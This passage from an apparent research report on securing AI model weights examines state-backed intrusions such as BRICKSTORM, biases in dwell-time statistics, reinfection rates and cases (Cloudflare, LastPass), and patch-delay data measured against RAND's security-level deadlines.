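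The group moved from the appliances to VMware vCenter, software that manages a company's virtual machines. It logged in with valid credentials, which malware on the appliances had probably captured. A vCenter administrator can clone any virtual machine, and in at least two cases the intruders cloned servers that held passwords and login data. They never switched the clones on, so the security software inside never ran. In one logged example, they cloned a domain controller and deleted the clone 28 minutes later. In another, they created an administrator account, used it to install BRICKSTORM, and deleted the account within 13 minutes.

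The intruders mainly wanted the email of particular people, including developers and system administrators. In several cases they also logged in to a company's internal code store with legitimate credentials and downloaded whole repositories as ZIP files. This would have looked like an employee fetching code. A thief with an authorised researcher's credentials could try the same with a store of weights, although the transfer would be much larger.

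The group also tried to keep the discovery of one intrusion from exposing the others. Yoder and colleagues found no malware sample or control address that the group had used against more than one victim, so a list of known bad files or addresses did little to help the next company. In several cases the intruders had already deleted BRICKSTORM from the live systems, and investigators found it only in old backups. The intruders also watched the defenders, and at one victim they installed a new copy after the investigation had begun.

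*From BRICKSTORM to GRIMBOLT* (Ukhanov, Sislo and colleagues, 2026) describes a related campaign by a group with notable overlaps. Since at least mid-2024, this group had been exploiting a zero-day in a Dell product for recovering virtual machines. The flaw was a fixed administrator password in the product. In September 2025 the intruders replaced BRICKSTORM with a newer backdoor, GRIMBOLT. Ukhanov and colleagues could not tell whether this was a planned upgrade or a reaction to the investigators, and they could not confirm how the group first got in.

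### What 90 days of logs leave out

Companies commonly keep activity logs for only 90 days, so they lose the record of most of a long intrusion. If an intrusion goes undetected for 393 days, the average for BRICKSTORM, the logs cover only the last 90. The records of the first 303 days, or 77% of the intrusion, are gone, including those of the break-in and probably the theft of the first credentials.

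The median dwell time for detected espionage cases is 122 days, so 90 days of logs would miss the start of more than half of them.

Mandiant recommends keeping administrators' logs from network devices for at least a year. A year of logs would still miss the first four weeks of an average BRICKSTORM case. Longer storage helps only if the intruder cannot wipe the logs, so Mandiant also advises sending them to a separate central store immediately.

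For an AI developer, a missing record of the weights being copied out might be the more serious gap. If a spy copies the weights on day 30 and the developer detects the intrusion on day 393, the record of the transfer has been gone for most of a year, and the developer cannot establish whether it still has the only copy. Mandiant notes that organisations without evidence of what intruders took may have to assume the worst and disclose it. A developer would have to decide whether to do the same for a model that might now be running on someone else's hardware.

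### Which way the errors push the figures

Published dwell times are too short because they leave out intrusions that nobody has detected. If a share *u* of all intrusions is never detected, the true median is the number of days within which defenders caught a share 0.5/(1 − *u*) of the *detected* intrusions. If *u* is 20%, for example, the true median is the number of days within which they caught 62.5% of the detected intrusions, instead of 50%. If *u* is above 50%, most intrusions are never detected, so the true median has no finite value.

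Suppose the invented data included two more spies who were never detected. The median stay for all seven would then be 200 days, but the published median would still be 120. Nobody knows what *u* is for real espionage.

The figures also understate dwell time because investigators can only count from the oldest surviving evidence, and intruders destroy evidence. In the 510-day case, a hidden page that accepted the intruders' commands was already on the web server when the record begins. CISA, the NSA and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security could not establish how long it had been there. The 393-day average has the same problem, because many of the BRICKSTORM intrusions had lasted longer than the victims kept logs.

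Other errors make the figures too high. A company that catches an intruder on the first afternoon has less reason to hire Mandiant, so quick detections by good in-house teams are probably scarce in the data. But companies with too little monitoring to suspect anything don't call an investigator either, so the overall effect of drawing the data from Mandiant's clients is hard to judge. For a well-staffed AI developer, the missing quick detections probably matter more, at least when the intruder is a criminal.

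Better detection can also temporarily lengthen median dwell time. When investigators learn to recognise a hidden backdoor, they find intrusions that began long ago, which count towards the statistics for the year of discovery. Mandiant released a scanner for BRICKSTORM in 2025, and several of its customers found the backdoor by searching their backups. Some of the rise in the median from 11 days to 14 may therefore reflect better detection.

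The median for one region can also change a lot while the global median barely moves. ITWeb reported that the median for Europe, the Middle East and Africa rose from 102 to 175 days in the same year that the global median went from 99 to 101. A three-day change in one year is not much of a trend by comparison.

For the most capable attackers, the intrusions missing from the data matter more than anything else. RAND warns that an analysis based only on detected operations would systematically underestimate how feasible and frequent advanced attacks are. This holds whatever the exact numbers, because attackers who are never caught don't appear in the data. RAND also states that most "advanced persistent threats", the industry's name for patient and usually state-backed intruders, remain for years before discovery, but the evidence for this is weaker. RAND cites a study of how long zero-day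 flaws and the tools that exploit them last, and a flaw can stay secret for years while individual intrusions begin and end.

### Which figure suits which attacker

RAND's five classes of operational capacity need different figures. The following matches are judgements, since Mandiant does not sort its cases this way.

| Class of attacker | Closest published figure | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
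| Amateurs and opportunists (OC1, OC2) | 14 days | Mandiant investigates targeted attacks, so few amateurs appear |
| Crime syndicates (OC3) | 5 days if they announce themselves, otherwise 9 to 25 | An announcement usually comes after the theft |
| Insiders (OC3) | 122 days, from North Korean IT workers | These workers mostly want to keep their jobs |
| Standard state operations (OC4) | 122 days as a minimum, 393 for careful groups | Undetected cases are missing |
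| Top-priority state operations (OC5) | None | Nobody can say how many are ever detected |

The 14-day median is a reasonable guide to ordinary crime, but a short dwell time is not very reassuring, because some attackers end it by announcing themselves. According to longform.social, ransomware made up 13% of Mandiant's investigations in 2025, and attackers announced themselves in 44% of ransomware cases. Those cases were about 6% of all investigations, but attackers raised the alarm in 14%. Many of the other announcements were presumably threats to publish stolen data. A syndicate that stole weights to extort their developer might reveal itself within a week, so the developer would have a short dwell time even though its weights had been stolen.

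The North Korean figure is the best available for insiders because it measures how long an employer takes to notice a hostile person with legitimate access. It is still an imperfect match, because someone who wants a salary benefits from behaving like a good employee for as long as possible, while an insider who wants the weights has to do something unusual at least once.

The BRICKSTORM campaign looks like OC4. It involved zero-days, custom malware and many victims at once, but there is no sign that a state devoted a thousand people to any one victim. The espionage median of 122 days also covers less capable groups, so a developer preparing for a standard state operation should treat it as a low estimate and plan for an intruder who stays a year or more.

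No published dwell-time figure fits OC5. An OC5 intrusion could last longer than 393 days, but it could also be short. Spies who read email have to stay to collect new messages, while someone who copies model weights can leave the same night. After that, the only evidence may be in the logs, and a developer that keeps logs for 90 days has that long to find it.

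## Reinfection: how often removed intruders return

Detecting an intruder helps only if the company can then remove them and keep them out. Nobody publishes an annual reinfection rate comparable to Mandiant's median dwell time. The evidence is two academic studies of fairly simple infections, several figures from security vendors, and detailed accounts of individual intrusions. These sources measure different things, because "reinfection" can mean any of four events.

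| Event | Example | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete removal | A backdoor that the security team missed keeps working | A poor clean-up, or a device that is hard to inspect |
| Re-entry through the same flaw | The owner deletes the malware but never installs the patch | Poor defence |
| Re-entry with stolen credentials | The intruder logs in with a password copied during the first intrusion | Poor defence, unless nobody could have known that the password had leaked |
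| New attack on a past victim | Another group tries another route | An attractive target |

In the hypothetical VPN gateway case, the security team had missed a backdoor, so the intrusion of 25 June continued the first one. Re-entry through an unfixed flaw is the clearest sign of poor defence because the owner has had a warning and a chance to act on it. A new attack shows only that somebody thinks the victim is worth attacking. If it succeeds, it is evidence about the company's defences, like any intrusion, but it does not mean that the earlier clean-up failed.

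Victims often can't tell which of these four happened, especially once the logs are gone, so most published figures mix several of them.

### Malware that a restart removes, and malware that it doesn't

In 2025 the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Australia's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, published an advisory on BADCANDY, a small program that attackers plant on Cisco network devices to control them remotely. Restarting the device removes BADCANDY, but it doesn't fix the flaw that let the attackers in or delete any administrator accounts they created, which sometimes have plausible names such as "cisco_support". The attackers also typically apply a temporary patch that hides the flaw. Restarting removes that patch too, so an owner who only restarts the device leaves it as exposed as it was before the attack.

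ASD estimated that attackers had potentially compromised more than 400 Australian devices with BADCANDY since July 2025, and that more than 150 were still compromised in late October. It believes the attackers notice when an owner removes BADCANDY and then break in again, even to devices whose owners ASD had already warned.

These figures don't give a reinfection rate, because the number of compromised devices falls with each clean-up and rises with each return or new victim. A drop from 200 to 150 could mean 50 clean-ups and no returns, or 150 clean-ups and 100 returns. The figures are still good evidence that attackers reuse an opening that the owner hasn't closed.

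Backdoors that survive restarts and standard clean-ups on network appliances are much harder to remove. These devices have little storage, and Kutscher notes that investigators may find too few traces on them to confirm that an attacker is present or to decide how far the clean-up must extend. The lack of traces also makes it hard to confirm that a clean-up has worked.

Mandiant also warns of malware in hypervisors, the software that runs virtual machines. Resetting everything inside a virtual machine does not remove an intruder from the hypervisor. A company that restores its systems from an infected backup also restores the intruder. Mandiant recommends that staff clean and check each system in an isolated environment before reconnecting it.

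### Hijacked websites and infected home devices

The largest measurement of reinfection is about ten years old. *Remedying Web Hijacking*, a 2016 paper by Li, Ho and colleagues from Berkeley and Google, examined 760,935 incidents from July 2014 to June 2015 in which attackers had taken over legitimate websites. Google's Safe Browsing system scanned for sites that attacked their visitors' computers, and its Search Quality system scanned for sites that attackers used for scams or to manipulate search results.

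Among sites that their owners had successfully cleaned, Google flagged 6.0% of the Safe Browsing sites and 22.3% of the Search Quality sites again within 30 days, or a little over 12% overall. These rates exclude the incidents that owners had failed to clean up by the end of the study, which were about 40% of the total.

A site counted as clean once Google no longer found symptoms, so a site with a dormant backdoor would have passed. Li and colleagues blame reinfection on backdoors, unchanged passwords and outdated software, but they could not establish whether two incidents on one site had the same cause. Of the Search Quality sites that attackers retook within the month, they retook more than 20% within a day and 85% within 15 days. If the later incidents had been unrelated attacks at a steady rate, only about half would have come in the first 15 days, so most were probably due to something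 the owner had failed to remove or repair.

Among sites with several incidents, 52.7% tended to take longer to clean up each successive one, and only 36.1% became faster.

*Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) found a lower rate for household devices infected with Mirai. This malware spreads between devices such as cameras, routers and storage drives, often by trying factory-set passwords. A European internet provider quarantined 97 customers with infected devices, blocking nearly all of their internet access and showing them cleanup instructions. The researchers tracked these customers for 35 days, then looked for new signs of infection over the next five months and found them for 5 of the 97 (5%). With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 2% to 12%.

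Their laboratory tests had suggested that reinfection would be much worse. The team infected seven vulnerable devices, restarted them to clear the malware, and reconnected them to the internet. Six caught Mirai again in less than an hour on average, and one of them, a router, caught it in under two minutes. The seventh, a camera, stayed clean for 48 hours because it refused all logins for half an hour after each failed attempt.

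Çetin and colleagues could not satisfactorily explain why the customers' devices did so much better. Many customers misunderstood the problem, and some ran antivirus software on a PC to clean an infected camera. Even among customers the provider never warned, most devices stayed clean once the malware was gone. So it is risky to infer a reinfection rate from the presence of a flaw alone.

Neither study provides a usable estimate for an AI developer. Website owners and households have much less security expertise than a developer, which should make the studies' reinfection rates too high. But the attackers in both studies were mostly looking for any vulnerable machine and had little reason to care about losing a particular one. A spy targeting one developer would care about losing access, which should make the rates too low.

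### Repeat victims of ransomware

Recent figures for ransomware are mostly much higher, and most come from surveys by companies that sell protection against it. These surveys include Semperis' *Ransomware Risk Report* (2026), CrowdStrike's *State of Ransomware Survey* of 1,100 security leaders, and a Barracuda Networks survey described in ITPro's *Nearly one-third of ransomware victims are hit multiple times*.

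An alternative is to count the victims whom criminals name on "leak sites", where they publish stolen data to pressure companies. Orange Cyberdefense (2024) examined data on 11,244 business victims of such extortion. Its parent company, Orange (2024), reported more than 200 cases of victims reappearing.

| Source | Group counted | What counts as a repeat | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, vendor survey | Victims who paid a ransom | Attacked again | 83% |
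| Semperis, vendor survey | Respondents | Targeted multiple times in 12 months | 69% |
| Barracuda, vendor survey reported by ITPro | Victims of a successful attack in the past 12 months | Affected more than once | 31% |
| Orange Cyberdefense, count of victims | Known extortion victims | Listed again | About 2% |

The figures range from 2% to 83% mainly because the companies counted different things. An organisation can be targeted many times without anyone getting in, so the Semperis figure is evidence that the targets were attractive, not that clean-ups failed. CrowdStrike's 83% covers only victims who paid, and we can't attribute it to the payment without a comparable figure for victims who refused.

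Barracuda's survey is the most useful of the surveys because it counts successful attacks. It found that 57% of organisations had suffered at least one within the year, and that 31% of those victims had suffered more than one. If attacks at that rate had struck organisations at random, each independent of the others, about 36% of victims would have had more than one. The survey therefore gives no sign that a first attack makes a second more likely. If the 57% is right, the high frequency of attacks could explain the repeats.

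The leak-site count misses victims whom criminals never name, and Orange Cyberdefense thinks the true number of victims is 50–60% higher than it can observe. A second listing also does not always involve a second intrusion. According to Techzine (2024), Orange Cyberdefense found three patterns: repeat attacks by the same group; old data that criminals had posted again, sometimes years later; and hackers selling on what they had.

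Black Kite's *2026 Ransomware Report* (2026) comes closer to explaining how intruders might return. The company, which sells risk monitoring, assessed 7,551 ransomware victims from outside, before and after their incidents. In the latest assessment, 43.5% still had critical unpatched vulnerabilities, and 30.8% had flaws listed in the KEV catalog. Exposure in "stealer logs", collections of passwords and other data that malware has taken from infected computers, was 175% higher than before the incidents. Cybersecurity Dive reported the findings as evidence that victims remain open to follow-up attacks after they finish responding to the first. That is a fair reading, but the findings don't measure how often intruders returned. Some of the flaws may also have become public only after the incident, rather than being left open during the clean-up.

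### An earlier compromise as the way in

In 2025, an earlier compromise was the way in for 10% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated and for 30% of ransomware cases (up from 15% in 2024). These percentages describe how attackers got in, though readers could easily mistake them for reinfection rates.

In many of these cases nobody had removed the first intruder. One group often hands its access to another within seconds, before the victim can clean up, so the two groups' activity is two stages of one intrusion.

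Another problem is that Mandiant measures the share of serious intrusions that followed an earlier compromise, whereas a reinfection rate is the share of removed intruders who return. Suppose that investigators handle 200 serious intrusions and trace 20 of them, or 10%, to an earlier infection that the victim thought it had removed. If 1,000 companies had removed such infections, the reinfection rate would be 2%, but if only 40 had, it would be 50%. Mandiant cannot know how many companies removed such infections, because a company that removes a small infection and has no further trouble has no reason to call an investigator.

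The figure does support Mandiant's advice to treat routine malware alerts as urgent. A minor infection on an AI developer's laptop might be the first stage of a more serious intrusion.

### Cloudflare and the credentials it missed

Cloudflare, a technically strong company whose global network protects and speeds up websites, cleaned up almost completely after a breach. In October 2023 an intruder at Okta, a company that manages logins for other firms, obtained a set of Cloudflare's credentials, and Cloudflare meant to replace all of them. *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, by Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas, reports that it missed one access token and three service accounts (accounts for software, not people) out of thousands, because staff wrongly believed that they were unused.

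The intruder began trying the stolen credentials on 14 November, 27 days after the Okta compromise. A day later they were inside Cloudflare's internal wiki and bug database, and on 16 November they created an account that looked like a normal employee's, in case Cloudflare closed the original one. They returned several days later, installed software for remote control, and looked at 120 of the company's 11,904 code repositories. They packed 76 of them for download. Cloudflare could not confirm whether the copies had left its network, so it treated them as stolen.

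An automated alert on 23 November led to the end of the intrusion. Staff disabled the stolen service account within 35 minutes and found the fake employee account 48 minutes after that. The last known activity was the next morning. Detection came just under eight days after entry, which is quick by the standards of dwell-time statistics. An intruder looking for model weights could have done a lot in that time, although Cloudflare's internal barriers stopped this one from reaching the global network or, according to the company, any AI models.

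This is a case of re-entry with stolen credentials, although the original theft took place at a supplier. Even if only 2,000 credentials had leaked, Cloudflare had dealt with 99.8% of them. When one missed credential is enough to let an intruder back in, a high success rate on each credential gives little protection. If staff have a 99.9% chance of correctly replacing each of 2,000 credentials, and mistakes are independent, the chance that they correctly replace all of them is 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 14%.

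Prince and colleagues believe the attacker worked for a state and wanted lasting access to the global network, so the second clean-up was much more drastic. Cloudflare replaced all of its more than 5,000 production credentials, examined 4,893 systems for traces of the attacker, and wiped and restarted every machine in its global network. This was the company's highest priority for over a month. CrowdStrike, which Cloudflare hired to check the work, found no activity that Cloudflare had missed.

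### LastPass and the key that seemed safe

LastPass, which sells a password manager, suffered two connected intrusions in 2022. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, later fined the company's UK subsidiary £1.2 million over them. The fullest account is the ICO's *Penalty Notice LastPass UK Limited* (2025).

The target was a backup of LastPass's customer database, stored in Amazon's cloud. To read it, a thief needed an access key for the cloud storage and an encryption key for the backup. LastPass kept the encryption key in its source code in encrypted form, and the key to decrypt it was in the password vaults of four senior employees.

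On 11 August 2022 an alert led LastPass to an intruder on a developer's laptop. The intruder had taken 14 of about 200 source code repositories, along with the encrypted backup key. LastPass brought in Mandiant, gave the developer a new laptop, and spent six weeks destroying and rebuilding the affected environment. It replaced the credentials the intruder could have read and, between 16 and 18 August, the Amazon access keys. It did not consider the encrypted key a risk because the means to decrypt it were stored elsewhere.

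But on 12 August, the day after the alert, someone had broken into the home computer of one of those four employees. They used a known flaw in Plex, a program for streaming films and music, to install software that recorded the employee's keystrokes, including the master password. That password opened both the personal and work vaults because the employee had linked them. A stolen browser cookie got them past the second login check. They exported the work vault on 20 August, after LastPass had finished changing its access keys, so the change did not keep them out.

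Between 19 August and 22 September, the intruder copied data from the backup, including personal data on 1.6 million British customers. Amazon's monitoring raised its first alert on 15 October, more than three weeks after the copying stopped. The alert went to a mailing list whose members nearly all worked for a sister company, and the LastPass security team did not learn of it until 2 November. The passwords in customers' vaults had a further layer of encryption, and the ICO has seen no evidence that anyone broke it.

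The case doesn't fit neatly into any of the four categories. The second intrusion used a new route, but it was so valuable only because of the key stolen in the first. It also began before the first clean-up was finished, so a strict count of reinfections would leave it out. The ICO could not confirm that the same attacker was behind both intrusions.

An AI developer that encrypts its stored weights could face a worse version of this problem. When LastPass decided not to replace the backup key, the backup had not yet been stolen, so encrypting it again with a new key might have protected it. If a thief already has an encrypted copy of the weights, a new key protects only the developer's copies. The developer would also have to destroy every copy of the old key, because a thief who later obtained one could decrypt the stolen weights.

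### State-backed intruders and later models

No general reinfection rate exists for state-backed intrusions. Calculating one would require a list of victims that had removed such an intruder, a fixed follow-up period, and a reliable way to detect intruders who came back. Victims have little reason to publish this information, and the most skilful returns would be missing from the data for the same reason that the longest dwell times are. The BRICKSTORM intruders who reinstalled their backdoor during an investigation are evidence that reinfection happens, but they don't show how often it does.

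A ransomware crew that loses access to one victim can attack another, but a state that wants a particular developer's models has few other places to get them. The safest assumption for a developer is therefore that a state-backed intruder will try to return. How often such attempts succeed is unknown.

Unless intruders are very likely to return, reinfection adds less to the risk of losing a particular model than the first stay does, because the first theft is irreversible. If an intruder has a chance *p* of copying the weights during each stay, and a chance *r* of returning after each removal, the chance of at least one theft is *p*/(1 − *r*(1 − *p*)). With invented values of 30% for *p* and 20% for *r*, that is 35%, compared with 30% if the intruder never returned. Halving the chance of return lowers the overall risk only to 32%, while halving the chance of theft during each stay lowers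 it to 18%.

A thief who has stolen one model has a reason to return when the developer trains its successor, and may already know how to get in. At Cloudflare, the intruder read internal pages on remote access and password resets, as well as tickets about the company's response to the Okta compromise. Similar information about an AI developer could make a later theft easier even if the first attempt failed.

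The developer would also want to confirm that its network was clean before training the next model on it, which is difficult. Suppose a clean-up has an 80% chance of removing an intruder completely, and a later search has a 50% chance of finding an intruder who remains. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the intruder is still there falls only from 20% to 11%. A second, independent search that also found nothing would lower it to 6%.

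After the intruder tried and failed to get into a server at Cloudflare's new data centre in São Paulo, the company sent the equipment back to the manufacturers for examination. They found nothing, but Cloudflare replaced the hardware anyway. That was feasible for a site that had not yet opened. An AI developer with the same doubts about a working training cluster would have to replace some of the world's most expensive computers or train its next model on machines it could not fully trust.

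## Patch delay: how long known flaws stay open

Intruders now get in most often through software flaws. In Verizon's 2026 data, 31% of breaches began with an exploited flaw and 13% with stolen credentials, previously the most common way in. Kutscher reports a similar share, 32%, for Mandiant's investigations. Companies can close many of these openings by installing existing patches. Published figures for how long this took in 2025 range from 9 to 43 days, mainly because "patched" can mean that one machine has the fix or that every machine does.

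### Nine days or 43

In 2025, organisations took a median of 43 days to fully resolve a flaw in the KEV catalog, up from 32 a year earlier, according to Verizon. They fully fixed 26% of these flaws, down from 38%. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026) gives a median of 9 days for KEV flaws in both years. Qualys is one of the scanning companies that contribute to Verizon's report.

Qualys and Verizon both seem to measure patching time from when a scan detects the flaw. Qualys says so explicitly, and CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* (2026) quotes Verizon as measuring the time for a flaw to be "fully patched by detection". Qualys times each instance, meaning one flaw on one machine, until that machine has the fix, whereas Verizon appears to measure until the organisation has fixed the flaw everywhere, since it uses the terms "full resolution" and "fully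 remediated".

A hypothetical company finds a flaw on 200 machines. Automatic updates fix the hundredth machine on day 9 and the 190th on day 28. The last machine is a server whose owner has left the company, and nobody restarts it until day 43. The median fix time is 9 days, which describes how the IT department handles its workload. An intruder needs only one vulnerable machine, so the 43 days to full resolution is closer to what matters to them.

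Counting by instance also gives large companies more influence. A company with 100,000 laptops counts a thousand times as much as one with 100, and laptops are among the easier machines to update automatically.

The starting event makes a difference too, as does the choice between a median and a mean:

| Clock starts | Clock stops | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A scan detects the flaw | The machine has the fix (Qualys) | Median 9 days, mean 23.6 |
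| CISA adds the flaw to the KEV catalog | The machine has the fix (Qualys) | Median 13 days, mean 36.5 |
| A scan detects the flaw | Every machine appears to have the fix (Verizon) | Median 43 days |

The Qualys figures exclude instances still unfixed when the study ended, about 9% of the total. If they were included, the median would be the time by which organisations had closed 55%, rather than 50%, of the instances they fixed by the end of the study. On Qualys's figures, that adds only about two days, so the omission explains little of the gap with Verizon.

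Verizon's median of 43 days probably covers only the flaws that organisations fully fixed, which were 26% of the total. A median for all flaws would have no finite value, because most were not fully fixed. Zafran's *Patches take weeks. Exploits take hours* (2026), a security vendor's summary of the Verizon report, adds that organisations had done nothing about 16% of the flaws, up from 12%. They had fixed the remaining 58% on some machines but not on others.

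Organisations could close 91% of instances but fully fix only 26% of flaws because one missed machine is enough to keep a flaw open. If each machine has a 91% chance of getting a fix, independently of the others, the chance that 14 machines all get it is 0.91¹⁴, or 27%. In practice the chances are not independent, since one decision often covers many machines, but the calculation shows how an organisation can fix most instances and still leave most flaws open on at least one machine.

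The rise from 32 days to 43 is less certain than either figure. The 32-day median in Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2025) covers flaws in edge devices. GreyNoise (2025), a company that monitors attack traffic, read the same report as giving a median of 38 days for all KEV flaws. If 38 days is the right baseline, the median rose by five days rather than 11. The fall in the share of flaws fully fixed, from 38% to 26%, doesn't have this problem because GreyNoise also gives 38% for all KEV flaws.

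Attackers often get in through edge devices. According to GreyNoise, organisations fully fixed 54% of edge-device flaws in the 2025 report, well above the rate for all KEV flaws, but left nearly a third completely unpatched, the highest share for any group Verizon tracked. A likely reason for both results is that a company has only a few gateways and firewalls, so it tends to patch all of them or none, whereas a browser flaw might be on thousands of machines.

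### The survival curve

A survival curve can account for flaws that haven't been fixed yet. Medical researchers use one to show what share of patients are still alive at each point after a diagnosis. For patching, the curve includes every instance of a flaw, fixed or not, and shows the share still open at each point after the starting event. The median time to fix is the point where the curve crosses 50%.

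Qualys built its curves from 1.01 billion records and measured time from the date CISA added each flaw to the KEV catalog. Each year runs from November to October, and the table gives the percentage of instances still open.

| Days after listing | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 61.5 | 70.7 | 60.0 | 68.1 |
| 28 | 44.6 | 34.8 | 27.0 | 35.0 |
| 91 | 32.4 | 19.4 | 14.6 | 20.6 |
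| 182 | 25.8 | 11.7 | 9.2 | 13.4 |
| 364 | 18.0 | 7.3 | 5.1 | 9.0 |

The curve for 2025 starts at 88%, because organisations had fixed 12% of instances before CISA listed the flaw. It falls steeply at first, with organisations closing about a third of the instances between day 7 and day 28. After three months it is almost flat. Between day 280 and day 364 the open share fell only from 9.7% to 9.0%, and at that pace clearing the rest would take another three years.

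This long tail is about 47 million instances. Qualys blames unclear ownership, old systems, restrictions on when staff may make changes, and machines that a company considers too critical to interrupt. The true number may be slightly higher, because Qualys could not follow flaws listed late in the year for a full 364 days.

The 2025 curve is worse than the 2024 curve at every point and roughly matches the one for 2023. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, even with a billion records. The main part of the same Qualys report uses calendar years and says 12% of flaws were still open after 90 days, while the appendix says 21% were still open after 91 days. Qualys warns that the two analyses differ slightly because they cover different dates. A two-month shift seems too small to explain a nine-point gap, so the analyses may also have selected their cases differently.

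### Has manual patching reached a limit?

Qualys attributes the 2025 setback to a growing workload. The number of KEV instances in its data rose from 68.7 million in 2022 to 295.8 million in 2024 and 527.3 million in 2025, nearly eight times the 2022 figure, while the number of organisations grew only modestly. Verizon's data show a smaller increase. The median organisation had 16 KEV flaws to patch in 2025, up from 11, according to CyberScoop.

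Abbasi (2026), who heads threat research at Qualys, argues in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* that patching teams have not slowed down. Abbasi reports that the median time from detection to closure stayed at 9 days while the amount of work grew by 78%, and that the mean fell from 32.0 days to 23.6. On this account, teams fix each flaw as quickly as before, but more flaws are waiting.

The steady median is weaker evidence than it looks because it covers only closed instances. If a team gives up on its slowest machines, its average repair time falls because those machines are no longer counted. The longer tail could therefore explain some of the fall in the mean.

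The earlier years also fit the explanation badly. Between 2023 and 2024 the number of instances more than doubled, yet the share still open at day 28 fell from 35% to 27%. If companies could absorb that increase and improve, the smaller percentage increase the following year did not necessarily exceed their capacity. It may have, but the new flaws could also have been harder to fix, or new customers could have been slower to patch than existing ones.

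The case is stronger for a limit on how much companies can patch in the first week. In all four years, 58% to 63% of instances were still open seven days after detection, despite new tools and more pressure from regulators. Abbasi quotes Verizon's suggestion that this may be an initial measurement of a "speed of light" for patching. Before a company installs an update on an important system, people have to test it, approve it and find a time when the system can go down. Hiring more staff shortens some of these steps but does not remove them.

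The comparison with physics goes too far, because the data are averages across thousands of organisations and don't show how fast any one of them could patch. Organisations fixed some instances before CISA listed the flaws, which is evidence that some don't wait for an official warning. Qualys, which sells automated patching, says that the limit applies to manual work and that automation could raise it.

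A company that wants to patch within a week therefore has to change how it works, for example by letting updates install automatically, accepting that some will break things, and keeping spare machines so that restarting one does not interrupt the service. The need may be growing. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) tells companies to prepare for an influx of patches as AI finds more flaws.

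### How far ordinary organisations miss RAND's deadlines

RAND's checklists for protecting model weights give example deadlines for installing updates. From SL2 onwards, a machine that misses its deadline loses access until it has the update.

| Level | Machines | Deadline | How far 43 days exceeds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Company devices | 14 days from release | 29 days |
| SL1 | Difficult cases, such as systems that cannot easily go down | About 30 days from release | 13 days |
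| SL2 | Personal devices | 7 days | 36 days |
| SL2 | Production systems | 21 days | 22 days |
| SL3 | Personal devices, critical updates | 2 days | 41 days |
| SL3 | Production systems, critical updates | 7 days | 36 days |

The median organisation takes three times as long to patch known flaws as SL1 normally allows, and misses even SL1's extended deadline by nearly two weeks. It takes twice as long as SL2 allows for production systems, and six times as long as SL3 allows for critical updates to those systems.

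Qualys's nine-day figure is a median for closed instances, so it doesn't show whether every machine met a deadline. A company could still make itself look much better by quoting it, because nine days is well inside the SL1 deadline and the 21 days that SL2 allows for production systems. After seven days, the SL3 limit for production systems, 60% of all instances were still open.

The comparison is rough, and three problems with it suggest that the real shortfall is larger than the table shows. First, RAND's SL1 deadline runs from the release of the update, while Verizon seems to count from when a scan finds the flaw. In the hypothetical VPN gateway case, the scan came three days after the release, so Verizon's count would miss those three days. Second, the 43-day figure seems to leave out flaws that organisations never finished fixing. Third, KEV flaws are among the most urgent, so companies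 probably patch them faster than the average update.

Other differences could make the companies look worse than they are. Verizon does not separate laptops from production systems, so the 43 days may come mostly from machines to which RAND would give more time. Some of the late machines may be switched off or disconnected from the network. A company that blocks late machines, as SL2 requires, can have a long recorded patch delay without much exposure. These differences are unlikely to explain a gap of 29 days, let alone the three-quarters of flaws that organisations did not fully fix.

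RAND's estimate that amateurs have a 40–60% chance of making progress with old flaws assumes a victim that meets the SL1 checklist. The average organisation in Verizon's data falls short of that checklist on patching, but the data cover every industry, and technology companies may well patch faster than most. If they don't, the estimate is probably too low for them.

### Exploitation before the patch

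Faster patching cannot stop attacks that happen before the patch is released. Time to exploit is the number of days from the release of a patch to the first known use of the flaw in an attack, so a negative number means that the attack came first. Mandiant estimates that the mean was minus 7 days in 2025. According to Qualys, Google's threat analysts put the mean at minus 1 day in 2024, based on 112 exploited flaws.

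A few very early attacks can bring the mean down to minus 7 days even if attackers usually start after the patch is released. For example, the mean would be minus 7 if attackers began exploiting nine flaws five days after the patch and a tenth 115 days before it, yet a quick company could have patched the first nine in time. The figure also covers only flaws that attackers exploited. Qualys estimates that under 1% of all published flaws are confirmed to be remotely exploitable and used in attacks.

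Qualys gives more detail on 52 KEV flaws for which it knows when exploitation began. It counts time from public disclosure of the flaw, not from the patch's release. Attackers exploited 26 of the 52 before disclosure and three more on the day of disclosure. They exploited the remaining 23 later, but the average organisation patched about 17 of these only after exploitation had begun, leaving about six that it patched in time. Even patching every flaw at the moment of disclosure would have preceded exploitation for at most 23 of the 52, or 44%.

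Qualys acknowledges that these 52 flaws are not a random sample. Researchers are more likely to establish the exact history of a flaw that attracted attention, and zero-days attract more attention than most flaws.

One of the 23 was a flaw that let attackers bypass the login on F5 network equipment. Exploitation began four days after disclosure, but the median time to fix the flaw was 231 days. A company that patched at RAND's SL1 deadline would have been ten days too late to stop the first attackers, and even SL3's seven-day deadline for production systems would have been too long. Companies often have no time to patch edge devices before attacks begin. GreyNoise reports a median of zero days from disclosure to mass exploitation for these devices, compared with five days for all KEV flaws.

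Attackers have a reason to use a zero-day sparingly, because its value depends on nobody looking for it, so the first attack does not reach every vulnerable company. Once the flaw is public, other attackers can study the patch to learn what it repairs, then look for machines that still lack it. Patching two days after disclosure therefore still protects a company from criminals who start using the flaw in the second week, though it may be too late to stop the spies who found it.

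Late patching remains useful for the same reason. Attackers exploited a flaw in WinRAR, a program for compressing files, 110 days before its disclosure, and the average organisation took another 137 days to fix it. Patching could not have prevented the first 110 days, but more than half of the 247-day exposure came afterwards. Attackers also exploited a flaw in Cisco's IOS XE, the software on many of its network devices, 30 days before disclosure, and the average fix took 263 days.

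Attackers also keep exploiting old flaws. According to Zafran's summary of Verizon's findings, 48% of KEV flaws belong to a group that is under active exploitation 96% of the time. Only a fifth of that group entered the public register of vulnerabilities in 2024 or 2025. Machines that are still unpatched are therefore at risk from flaws that other companies dealt with years ago.

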